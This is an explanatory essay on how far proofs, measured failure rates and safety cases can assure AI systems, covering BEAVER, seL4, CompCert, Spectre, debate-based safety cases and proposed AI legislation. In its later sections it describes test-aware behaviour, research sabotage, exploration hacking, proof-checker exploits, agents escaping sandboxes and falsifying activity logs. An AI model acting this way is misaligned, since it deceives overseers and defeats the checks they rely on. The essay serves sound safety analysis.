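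*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their estimated probabilities. A one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. The paper targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ and introduces a way to score such estimates that accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms. Like ARC's experiments, it concerns a single output token, but deception has no characteristic token. The estimates from these methods also apply only to the input distribution the researcher chose.

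### Bounding everything a model might answer

A language model's answer to a prompt is random, so a few samples are not enough to determine how likely it is to pass a given check. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on this probability from the model's exact probabilities for each next token. The bounds hold with certainty, whereas a confidence interval can be wrong.

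BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, at each step taking the most probable branch it has not yet resolved. If the branch is a finished answer, BEAVER runs the check on it. Otherwise, it runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Suppose the answers known to pass have a total probability of 0.70, those known to fail have 0.12 and the unresolved branches have 0.18. The probability of passing must then lie between 0.70 and 0.88. If the next branch is a finished answer with probability 0.10 that passes, the bounds narrow to 0.80 and 0.88. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration resolves every branch above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

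BEAVER tested five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for leaking email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, most of which used hostile system prompts to provoke bad behaviour. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of failing the check. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky for Llama-3.3-70B and only one as safe. For Qwen3-4B, it certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe and left the rest undecided. On one task, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method that also gave guaranteed bounds. A typical prompt took about two minutes.

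These models are far larger than the competition networks described above, but their answers were limited to 16 or 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of branches grows quickly with length. A failure rate of up to 10% also counted as "safe". To certify a rate below one in a million, BEAVER would have to leave no more than a millionth of the total probability unresolved, but for Qwen3-4B on toxicity it left an average of 22%. The bounds apply only to the prompts tested, although Wadhwa and colleagues also sample prompts to get a statistical bound for a wider set.

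BEAVER can also test whether a model's written reasoning is a good guide to its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and bounded the probability that a bad answer would follow. Among cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing it in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. This mismatch doesn't show that either model intended to mislead anyone.

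### A check for deception

BEAVER accepts any automatic check that gives a fixed verdict on the text of an answer. A check for deception would also need information about what the model represents as true, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Researchers who look for this information inside language models often use a simpler stand-in network, trained to imitate part of the model with features that people can label.

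*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a request about cultivating a pathogen activates features that reveal its subject. After a small change of wording, the dominant features relate to workplace culture instead, and a safety auditor relying on them would let the request through. In tests on five families of models, replacing a single word with a synonym often changed many of the 20 most active features.

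They then used verification tools to prove limits on how far the stand-ins could differ at individual layers from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would survive changes of wording. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next token after 21% of the single-word replacements.

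The tools cannot yet verify GPT-2 as a whole, although the version tested has slightly fewer parameters than VGG-16. Ladner and Althoff propose proving a result for each block of layers and then linking the results, but the regions they could verify were still too small to link, by a factor of five for one layer. A stand-in could also match the model's calculations closely but have no feature for the behaviour that matters, such as deception, so an auditor would see no sign of it.

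Moon and Varshney argue that no method that acts on the model itself can give a guarantee for every circumstance. The collision-avoidance proofs are a counterexample within their limited regions, because they cover every input there without assuming anything about how training shaped the network. But Moon and Varshney's conclusion fits language model agents well today. A proof that such an agent will not deceive would need an exact definition of deception and would have to cover every conversation the agent might have.

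## Whether guarantees rest on tested assumptions

A guarantee means that a certain failure cannot happen if certain assumptions hold. A computer can check the reasoning that leads from the assumptions to the conclusion, but people have to find out by observation whether an aircraft's sensors are accurate or a patient's kidneys work. So every guarantee about a system in use rests on assumptions that need evidence, and much of that evidence comes from tests. A guarantee still differs from a measured failure rate, because a 1% doubt about an assumption has very different consequences from a 1% chance of failure on every run. Engineers can also often test an assumption more thoroughly than they can test a language model.

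### Fetzer's argument and the replies

The philosopher James Fetzer made the best-known case against program proofs in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer causes physical events, and people can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

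The target was C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written in 1969 that programming is an exact science and that deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal every consequence of running it. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, a review of the dispute by the logician Jon Barwise, quoted this sentence. A reader pointed out that the quotation was missing the words "in any given environment", which make Hoare's claim conditional too. Barwise replied that the claim was still ambiguous, because "environment" could mean the computer's real surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

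In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a promise of absolute certainty that nobody had made. The two sides disagreed little on substance. Fetzer replied that verification was not useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform.

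The promise had some basis, though. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989), one of the founders of AI, wrote that the field's goal was to eliminate the need to test programs on individual cases. He also listed five reasons a verified program might still fail: faults in the machine, its manual, the compiler, the proof checker or the specification.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter refutation. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every program meets it, and the proof takes one step. This shows that proofs about real programs are possible, but it works only because the specification places no requirements on the machine. The empty property that Claude wrote for the document-searching agent had the same defect.

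Barwise treats program verification as applied mathematics. A verification theorem is about a model of the computer, so it is only as useful as the model is accurate, just as an astronomer's prediction of an orbit depends on a model of the solar system. Models of computers are unusually good because engineers designed the computers. Models of a program's users and surroundings are far worse, and Barwise thought the solar system was easier to model than either.

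McCarthy illustrates the difference with a program that controls landings at an airport. One specification might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after its sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. Anyone can verify this from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. Another might require that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on the sensors and radio working, the pilots obeying instructions and every aircraft using the system. The proof that an agent's software keeps to a spending limit similarly depends only on the program and its language, while the proof that a pump never overdoses a patient also depends on conditions outside the program.

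Fetzer's premise is correct, but it applies equally to bridges and satellites, and engineers still do calculations for those. The premise doesn't establish how often the assumptions behind a proof are false. Verified software has been in use long enough to provide some evidence on that question.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can reach which memory and devices. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, reported a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C match their specification. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly language were correct. According to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines.

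The project now publishes its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly language are correct (on ARM processors).
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. The proof checker cannot confirm that their list is complete.
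- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can travel.

The developers acknowledge on seL4's page that the last assumption is false. The proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not information that someone could infer from how long an operation takes.

For some processors, users no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct, because an automatic tool now proves that the compiled code matches the C code. Anyone who wants to trust the kernel's software can concentrate on about 1,500 lines of unverified code, which is much less work than checking the whole kernel for mistakes.

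seL4's developers still run tests. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, asked Gerwin Klein, who led the proof, what was left to test. Klein's list included code the proof assumes is correct, configurations it doesn't cover, speed, and whether the kernel's interface does what its designers intended. Checking the interface tests the specification, since the proof shows only that the kernel matches the specification. Paulson, who created the proof assistant used for seL4, thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary.

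### Where testers found bugs in verified software

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the original program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it along with many ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They used their tool, Csmith, to generate random programs, then compared the results of compiling each program with different compilers. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

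That included CompCert, but its bugs lay outside the proof. Six mistranslations came from the unverified front end, which converted C into the simpler language where the proof began. Two more problems came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on the size of a number that has to fit inside an instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, but it allowed numbers too large for the real processor's instructions. Another program caught these numbers before they could do harm.

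CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith could find no mistranslations in the development version. In a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the testers say they had used about six years of processor time on the search. A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster, and the testers had found bugs in those stages in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

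Finding no bugs here is more informative than most zero results, because the same tool had found hundreds in comparable software. The stock attack also never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but it would have failed with or without a defence.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, published by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues in 2017, reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of the same data consistent across several computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave customers wrong results. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, the rest were in specifications and verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols.

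*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes random tests of a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In 105 million runs, the verified code produced no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside it. One was in a parser that nobody had verified, and it could be used to disable the program. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that every program compiled from the Lean language depends on. The runtime bug is more worrying because it undermines every proof about such programs.

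A handful of systems built by specialists can't show how often assumptions fail in general. But they suggest looking for failures outside the verified code. Paulson says the evidence so far is that testers do not find bugs in the verified code itself.

### Processors and ciphers

Some false assumptions go unnoticed for decades. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early, then discards the results if the prediction was wrong. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit the traces this discarded work leaves in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. A hostile program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses and use them to reconstruct data it has no permission to read.

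Most fast processors of the time were vulnerable to Spectre, even when they ran correct software. Suppose a verified program checks that a request lies within a list before reading it. The processor may guess that the check will succeed, read memory beyond the list, and then discard what it read. The program has met its specification according to the processor's manual, but a secret stored in that memory has still leaked. Few people had stated the assumption that discarded work has no visible effects, let alone tested it. seL4's developers had at least excluded timing from their claim, so Spectre did not contradict their proof, but a customer with secrets on the machine still needed another defence.

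Cryptography depends on a different kind of assumption, that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve one of these problems. Nobody has proved that the problems are hard, but people believe they are because skilled mathematicians and codebreakers have tried to solve them for decades and failed. Paulson notes that when engineers verify a larger security system, they usually assume that the encryption inside it is unbreakable.

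RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. In February 2020, Fabrice Boudot, Pierrick Gaudry and colleagues factored RSA-250, a test number 829 bits long. The computation would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Confidence in 1024-bit keys had been falling for many years as methods improved and computing became cheaper, and standards bodies had already told people to move to longer keys. A proof that assumes 1024-bit keys are safe therefore provides less assurance than it did in the 1990s, although every step of it is still valid.

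A record of failed attacks on a mathematical problem is closer to a good adaptive test than to a random sample, because the attackers chose the most promising methods and learned from one another. A more capable attacker can still change that record quickly.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

For years, Google's OSS-Fuzz project has tested open-source libraries by *fuzzing*, or running them on enormous numbers of varied inputs to see whether they crash. Each test begins at an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library. A fuzz test shows only that the code didn't crash on the inputs it received. Anthropic and the company Theorem used these tests as specifications and set out to prove that the code wouldn't crash on any input.

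Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describe successful proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Claude proved that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have covered them all. The work took a few weeks and also exposed bugs that years of testing had missed.

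The limits are just as specific. EconoTimes lists these conditions:

- The program runs as a single thread and includes all the code it needs in one file.
- It runs on a processor of the RISC-V type, with Linux behaving as the model describes.
- It has a fixed amount of memory.
- The input arrives through one of the 239 entry points.

A library can meet all of these conditions and still have bugs. For example, a library that decodes every photograph upside down without crashing satisfies the property. Claude also could not prove some entry points, and Anthropic has published their specifications.

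The choice of processor matters because most laptops and servers use another type, x86. A developer who compiles the same library for x86 gets a different file, which the RISC-V proof doesn't cover. The x86 instruction set is also harder to model than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that its developers believe is the first published one about a complete Linux process running an x86 file.

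Both projects prove facts about compiled files instead of source code, so their proofs don't depend on a compiler being correct. They still rely on accurate descriptions of the processor and of how Linux treats a running program, but Leip expects this to leave much less to trust overall. The same descriptions work for programs written in any language.

### What a person can check

Smith (2026) gives the size of the Anthropic project in the title of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion lines. Nobody will read that many lines, and nobody needs to, because the proof checker examines every one. People still have to examine whether the property is the right one, whether the description of the machine is accurate and whether the checker itself is sound.

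Keles argues that the assumptions behind a claim of formal verification are difficult to check, and that a mistake in any of them can undermine the whole claim. A bug report is much easier to check, because anyone can run the program on the reported input. Keles would like people to say which properties of which program have been proved, instead of calling software "formally verified".

The comparison with bug reports is fair when a test finds a bug, but if 10,000 runs of the email assistant find nothing, there is no report to check. Anyone who wants to rely on that result has to find out how the developer chose the inboxes and whether the judge would have recognised a leak, which is no easier than reading a specification.

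Proofs now take less effort, so readers also can no longer treat a proof's existence as a sign that the proven property matters. When a proof took 20 person-years, they could reasonably assume that nobody had done that much work to prove something trivial. The experts' reputations depended on the work, and others reviewed it and built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software described as verified a thousandfold, which is far more than those experts can review.

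A guarantee can also fall short when a model translates a program into a formal language before proving anything about it, because the proof applies to the translation. If the translation leaves out a fault in the original, the proof cannot reveal it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, while welcoming the 16 sets of bug fixes that Claude Opus 5.5 produced when it applied this method to one of Anthropic's own software kits.

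Opinions differ on how easily the checker can be fooled. Kleppmann thinks it is so small that getting a false proof past it is virtually impossible. Keles reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider that a model may have exploited a flaw in Lean's core, and that a separate tool for validating proofs is becoming standard. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* takes the more pessimistic view in its title. A second, independently written checker is a sensible precaution when the proof comes from a model that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

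Outsiders can do this kind of review. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1's developers had published a list of assumptions. Some were standard, such as the soundness of Lean, and others were particular to their work, such as the correctness of certain lookup tables. The reviewers then catalogued the assumptions and proven results in the proof files. Lean makes this easier because developers must declare as an axiom any statement they want it to accept without proof, and reviewers can search for those declarations.

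### A 1% doubt and a 1% failure rate

A sceptic might argue that a guarantee is no better than a measured failure rate, because the assumptions behind a proof rest on tests and experience, and tests can only provide statistics.

Let $A$ mean that all the assumptions hold for as long as the system is in use, and let $F$ mean that the system fails at least once in that time. The chance of a failure is

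$$P(F)=P(\text{not }A)\,P(F\mid \text{not }A)+P(A)\,P(F\mid A)\;\le\; P(\text{not }A)+P(F\mid A).$$

The chance that a system fails is at most the chance that some assumption is false plus the chance that it fails when all the assumptions hold. With a valid proof, the second term is zero. If an engineer puts the chance of a false assumption at 1%, then by that estimate the chance that the system ever fails is at most 1%, however often people use it.

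| Number of runs | Chance of any failure: valid proof, 1% doubt about its assumptions | Chance of any failure: 1% failure rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 1% | 1% |
| 10 | at most 1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | at most 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | at most 1% | 99.996% |

The proof gives at least a 99% chance that the failure never happens, whereas the failure rate gives about a one in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure.

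A measured failure rate and a proof that rests on a doubtful assumption may lead to the same average number of failures. A 1% failure rate means about ten failures in 1,000 runs. If the assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and every run fails when it is, the average is also ten. The failure rate may even be preferable for harm that adds up and that the developer can correct, such as misleading summaries, because the first few cases give a warning, whereas a false assumption can affect every customer at once, as Spectre did. The proof is much better for a failure that must never happen.

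The measured rate also depends on assumptions about the test inboxes and the judge, so both terms in the inequality apply to statistical assurance. Even if a developer had no doubt about the tests, 10,000 clean runs would be consistent with a leak rate as high as 0.0003, and at that rate a leak would be practically certain in a million runs.

The sceptic is right, however, that the 1% in the example is a judgement, and an engineer may have little basis for choosing it over 5%. Doubts also add up, so with ten assumptions and a 1% doubt about each, the bound rises to 10%, and with a hundred it is useless. This is a good reason to prove the compiler's output correct instead of trusting the compiler, as seL4's developers did. The bound also leaves out assumptions that nobody thought of, unless the engineer adds an allowance for them, and before 2018 few engineers would have added enough.

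Some assumptions also have a failure rate. A cosmic ray can change a value in memory at any moment, and the patient in the pump example has an hourly risk of kidney failure. An assumption that holds today but has a 1% chance of failing each year has a 39% chance of failing within 50 years. An engineer who says that a key length is safe must therefore say for how long.

Ordinary use can reduce doubt about an assumption, but only if a false assumption would cause noticeable failures during that use. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a processor has a certain flaw, and the flaw would make one run in 1,000 fail. After 10,000 clean runs, the chance that the processor has the flaw drops below one in a million. If the flaw matters only for an input that no ordinary customer would send, the chance is still 1% after those runs.

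### Testing an assumption without the AI

Engineers can test many of the assumptions behind an enforcement layer without running an AI model. They can give a compiler random programs, feed a payment checker millions of made-up requests and read the few hundred lines that no proof covers. They can usually say exactly what would count as a failure. A compiler also translates a program the same way whether a tester or a customer supplied it, whereas a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

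Paulson warns against expecting too much from testing assumptions. A driver can judge a car from a short trip, but software is more like a car that handles perfectly and might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew under it. Tests of an assumption have the same statistical limits as other tests, and they are most useful when the component is small enough for people to inspect as well.

Other assumptions are harder to isolate. An engineer has to consider everything on the machine to confirm that an agent has no unchecked route to the outside world. Checking that a specification matches what people want means asking them, and they may not know until they see the result.

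Some assumptions become riskier as models become more capable. If the payment checker is correct, the model's intelligence makes no difference. But suppose the checker mishandles one request in $10^{15}$. At a million random requests a day, the error would appear about once in 2.7 million years, which most engineers would happily accept. A model that understands how such errors arise might find that request in an afternoon. Anthropic says that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. Engineers who rely on flaws being rare are losing that protection.

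The inequality still holds if an attacker searches for a false assumption, because it is calculated as if failure were certain whenever an assumption is false. Such a search can raise the chance of failure to the bound but not above it. An attacker who can *make* an assumption false is more dangerous, because the engineer's original estimate of how likely the assumptions are to be false no longer applies.

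| Assumption | How people can test it | What a more capable model might do | Can an attacker make it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiler translates correctly | Random programs; proof of its output | Find a rare mistranslation | Only by tampering with the compiler |
| The processor works as described | Measurements; searches for side effects | Find effects that the manual omits | Yes, with physical access, for instance by lowering the voltage |
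| A mathematical problem is too hard to solve | Years of attempts to solve it | Solve it | No |
| Every action passes through the checker | Inspection; attempts to get round it | Find another route | Yes, if the agent can install a tool that opens one |
| The policy forbids what its owner wants forbidden | Reading it; trying examples | Find a harmful action that it permits | Yes, if the attacker can influence whoever writes it |
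| People read what they approve | Experiments with planted bad requests | Write more convincing requests | Yes, by persuading or tiring them |

The first two rows are the safest and have the most evidence behind them, from decades of engineering. The policy is weaker, and one that allowed too much may have caused CaMeL's single failure in 40 new cases. Human approval is the weakest of all when the model is persuasive, so an engineer who needs a strong guarantee should not make it depend on a person noticing something.

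Capable models can also help the defender. They wrote the proofs for the 123 libraries, and they can search for false assumptions before an attacker does. When a proof removes a part from the trusted base, both sides have fewer places to search, and the defender can repair the flaws it finds. If the weakness is in a mathematical problem that the guarantee relies on, the defender may be able to switch to longer keys or a different problem, provided the weakness becomes public before somebody uses it.

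Measured behaviour offers no comparable way to separate the sources of doubt. Trusting that an assistant's advice is honest because it was honest in tests depends largely on one assumption, that the model behaves in use as it did in tests. Nobody can test that assumption without the model, and a misaligned model that recognises tests makes it false without an attacker's help.

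## Combining measured rates and proofs in a safety case

The email assistant needs both kinds of assurance. Software can enforce a rule about where its messages go, but nobody can prove that its summaries are honest, so the developer has to measure how often they mislead. A *safety case* combines such evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence publication, and researchers have since adapted it to AI.

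### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

A safety case starts with a top claim about the whole system in a particular setting. The developer splits this claim into subclaims, and splits those again until evidence can support each one directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. For example, "no failures in 10,000 tests" supports "failures are rare in use" only if the tests resemble actual use.

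A good case also records its *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists them for a worked example about a company called RobotCorp. One is that two claims rest on the same evaluation method, so a fault in that method would undermine both. An open defeater shows where the developer needs more evidence, but it does not mean that the case will fail.

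*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that advanced AI is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. According to AISI, capability tests are enough for some severe risks as long as models lack the abilities those risks require. Developers of more capable models need arguments about control or trustworthiness.

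### A case for the email assistant

Suppose the assistant can send messages but not payments, the office has 400 approved addresses, and the assistant writes 12,500 summaries a year. The top claim is that the chance of it causing a loss of more than \$10,000 within a year is below 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Enforcement supports the subclaim that no message goes to an unapproved address. Engineers have read the code that checks each message and tried to bypass it. They estimate a 1% chance that one of their assumptions is false, and this figure doesn't grow with the number of messages.

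The approved list also has to be right, because the software will correctly allow a message to a former supplier whose address is still on it. If an auditor checks 100 of the 400 addresses at random and finds no errors, up to ten of the 400 could still be wrong at 95% confidence. But the auditor can check all 400 in a day or two, whereas nobody can test every possible email. After a full audit, the list could still be wrong if the auditor made a mistake or an address later changes hands. The office allows another 1% for these possibilities.

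Two people compare 3,000 summaries with the original emails and find six that are seriously misleading. The observed rate is 0.2%, and the 95% upper bound is about 0.39%. The office should expect about 25 misleading summaries a year, and perhaps as many as 49. Most will do little harm. The manager guesses that one in 1,000 leads to a loss of more than \$10,000 before anyone notices. With that guess, the chance of such a loss is at most 4.9% a year.

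| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it | Allowance for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message goes to an unapproved address | Enforcement | The assistant has another route out | 1% |
| The approved list is right | Audit | An address changes hands after the audit | 1% |
| Misleading summaries rarely cause a large loss | A measured rate and a guess about its consequences | People act on summaries more often than the manager thinks | 4.9% |

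The three allowances add up to 6.9%, so the top claim holds, but it depends on the manager's guess. If one misleading summary in 500 caused a large loss, the total would be 11.8% and the claim would fail. By the rule of three, the office would have to see 3,000 misleading summaries without a large loss to support the guess at 95% confidence, which would take 120 years at 25 a year.

Better proofs would make little difference here. Cutting the doubt about enforcement from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only to 6.0%. The office would gain much more by asking staff to open the original email before any decision worth more than \$10,000. It could check whether they do so by planting harmless errors in a few summaries and counting how many people notice.

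The measured rate also has defeaters. The 3,000 summaries came from ordinary mail, so the rate does not cover emails that a stranger writes to distort their summaries. A new version of the model would need a new test, and the rate could be meaningless if the model recognises the test. The method used to calculate the 0.39% bound also sets it too low up to one time in 20, and the total does not include this risk.

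Listing doubts can also lead the developer to change the design. A reviewer might notice that none of the three subclaims rules out the assistant sending staff records to an approved supplier. The developer could then add a rule that anything drawn from those records may go only to staff, and enforce it with labels like those in FIDES.

### The same assistant in an AI laboratory

Suppose an AI company uses the assistant to summarise experiments and recommend safety methods for its next model. The rule about addresses would then protect very little, because a false result would mislead the approved readers themselves.

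The measured rate also supports a weaker safety claim if the model could choose when to fail. If the assistant writes 1,000 research summaries a year, a bound of 0.39% allows about four misleading ones. If these occurred at random, most would concern minor experiments. A model that was sabotaging the research could mislead the company on its four most important decisions with the same failure rate. One bad decision could affect every model the company builds afterwards. The company therefore needs evidence about why the summaries fail as well as how often.

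A research assistant that writes and runs code is also harder to confine. According to Lu and Bengio, the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment got out through the service that installed their software. In other tests, the agents' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Some agents developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run. A safety case that relies on such records therefore needs evidence that the agent cannot alter them. Lu and Bengio suggest copying the agent's actions to a separate monitor through a one-way channel that the agent cannot write to.

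### Training a research agent by debate

Buhl and three colleagues at AISI wrote their sketch for a similar setting. In it, an agent somewhat better than people at AI research works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

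People can't easily judge such work, so the developers train the agent through *debate*. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge's decision between them determines their rewards in training. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, a prover breaks its answer into smaller claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The judge is a model that simulates human judgement. If honesty is the best strategy for both systems, training should push them towards honesty.

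The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought both systems close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent's answers are wrong in at most a small share of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
3. Continued training keeps the share below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$, while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The theory mostly supports the link between good play and correct answers. Nobody can check the answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every argument and counterargument and consults a judge on each line of reasoning, which would take far too much computation to run. A finished safety case would contain a proof that a short debate between good players gives nearly the same result as this procedure. Another proof would show that the estimator needs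 only moderately more computing power than the prover (formally, a polynomial factor), since a result about players with unlimited power would not apply to real models.

Other steps need measurement. The developers would check that further training brings little improvement and run trial debates on questions with known answers to see how often human judges are wrong. They would also test whether the simulated judge is capable of deception. Even a perfect proof about debate would be of little use if the judges shared a bias that led them to reward false answers.

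Buhl and colleagues leave several important assumptions open:

- **The models have not held back.** A model might avoid certain successful strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, which the researchers call exploration hacking. Nobody knows how to rule this out reliably, and they call it a major gap.
- **Training can find the best play.** The proof that good players exist does not show that ordinary training will produce them.
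- **False arguments don't win by being hard to refute.** The new form of debate is meant to prevent this, but to be useful it needs the answers to be stable when the estimated probabilities change slightly.
- **Human judges are good enough.** Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts.

Developers could test for exploration hacking by freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator against it. If the prover's reward hardly falls, it was probably playing as well as it could. This test would be a measurement, so the theoretical argument depends on measurement at the point where a deceptive model could do most to undermine the argument.

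The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost and $k$ the number of decisions before the next round of training. If the training signal were perfect, the total loss over $T$ decisions would be at most of the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T},$$

so the average loss per decision would shrink as the agent kept working. This bound is useful only if $\rho k$ is small. A wrong choice of test data may waste an afternoon, but a false result about whether the next model is safe could cost far more.

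A low average error rate could also hide a few runs in which every action is bad, so extra checks on each finished paper are important. Buhl and colleagues would accept a paper only if it passed every one of several debates. Using several debates would help most if they failed for different reasons, and less if every judge tended to miss the same errors.

They do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for alignment from their sketch. They suggest combining it with behavioural tests and evidence from inside the model, since several independent arguments might make a decent case even if each has flaws.

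### What developers' own reports rely on

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its deployed models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would sabotage work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, arguing that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and probably couldn't carry out complicated sabotage undetected. The evaluation group METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though it disputed some of the evidence and reasoning.

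That is effectively a safety case, though it isn't called one. No proof supported its main conclusion, and nearly all its evidence was measured, through tests of the model's behaviour and abilities and experience of its use.

Anthropic's reports have since grown to hundreds of pages, but their length does not show that they are complete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the essay's admission about these reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A reviewer who sees only the finished report can check its reasoning but cannot find tests that the company left out.

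### What rules and proposals demand

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. To follow its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models must test them, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and explain to regulators why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, which is close to a list of defeaters. Developers largely set the risk limits themselves, and the code doesn't require proof.

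Three members of the US Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks on companies' work and civil penalties. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The announcement gives no figure for this limit on risk and mentions no requirement for proof.

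Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation and accepts that developers can never reduce the risks to zero. According to the details quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block any that presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". This plan, too, would require tests and a limit on risk, but not proof. Amodei also says, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that obeying such a law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

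Another part of the plan would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. This rule depends much less on judging whether a model is safe. An inspector could check the wait from dates and computer records, much as an enforcement layer checks a spending limit, although someone would still have to decide which models count as much more capable. Lifland supports the wait but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

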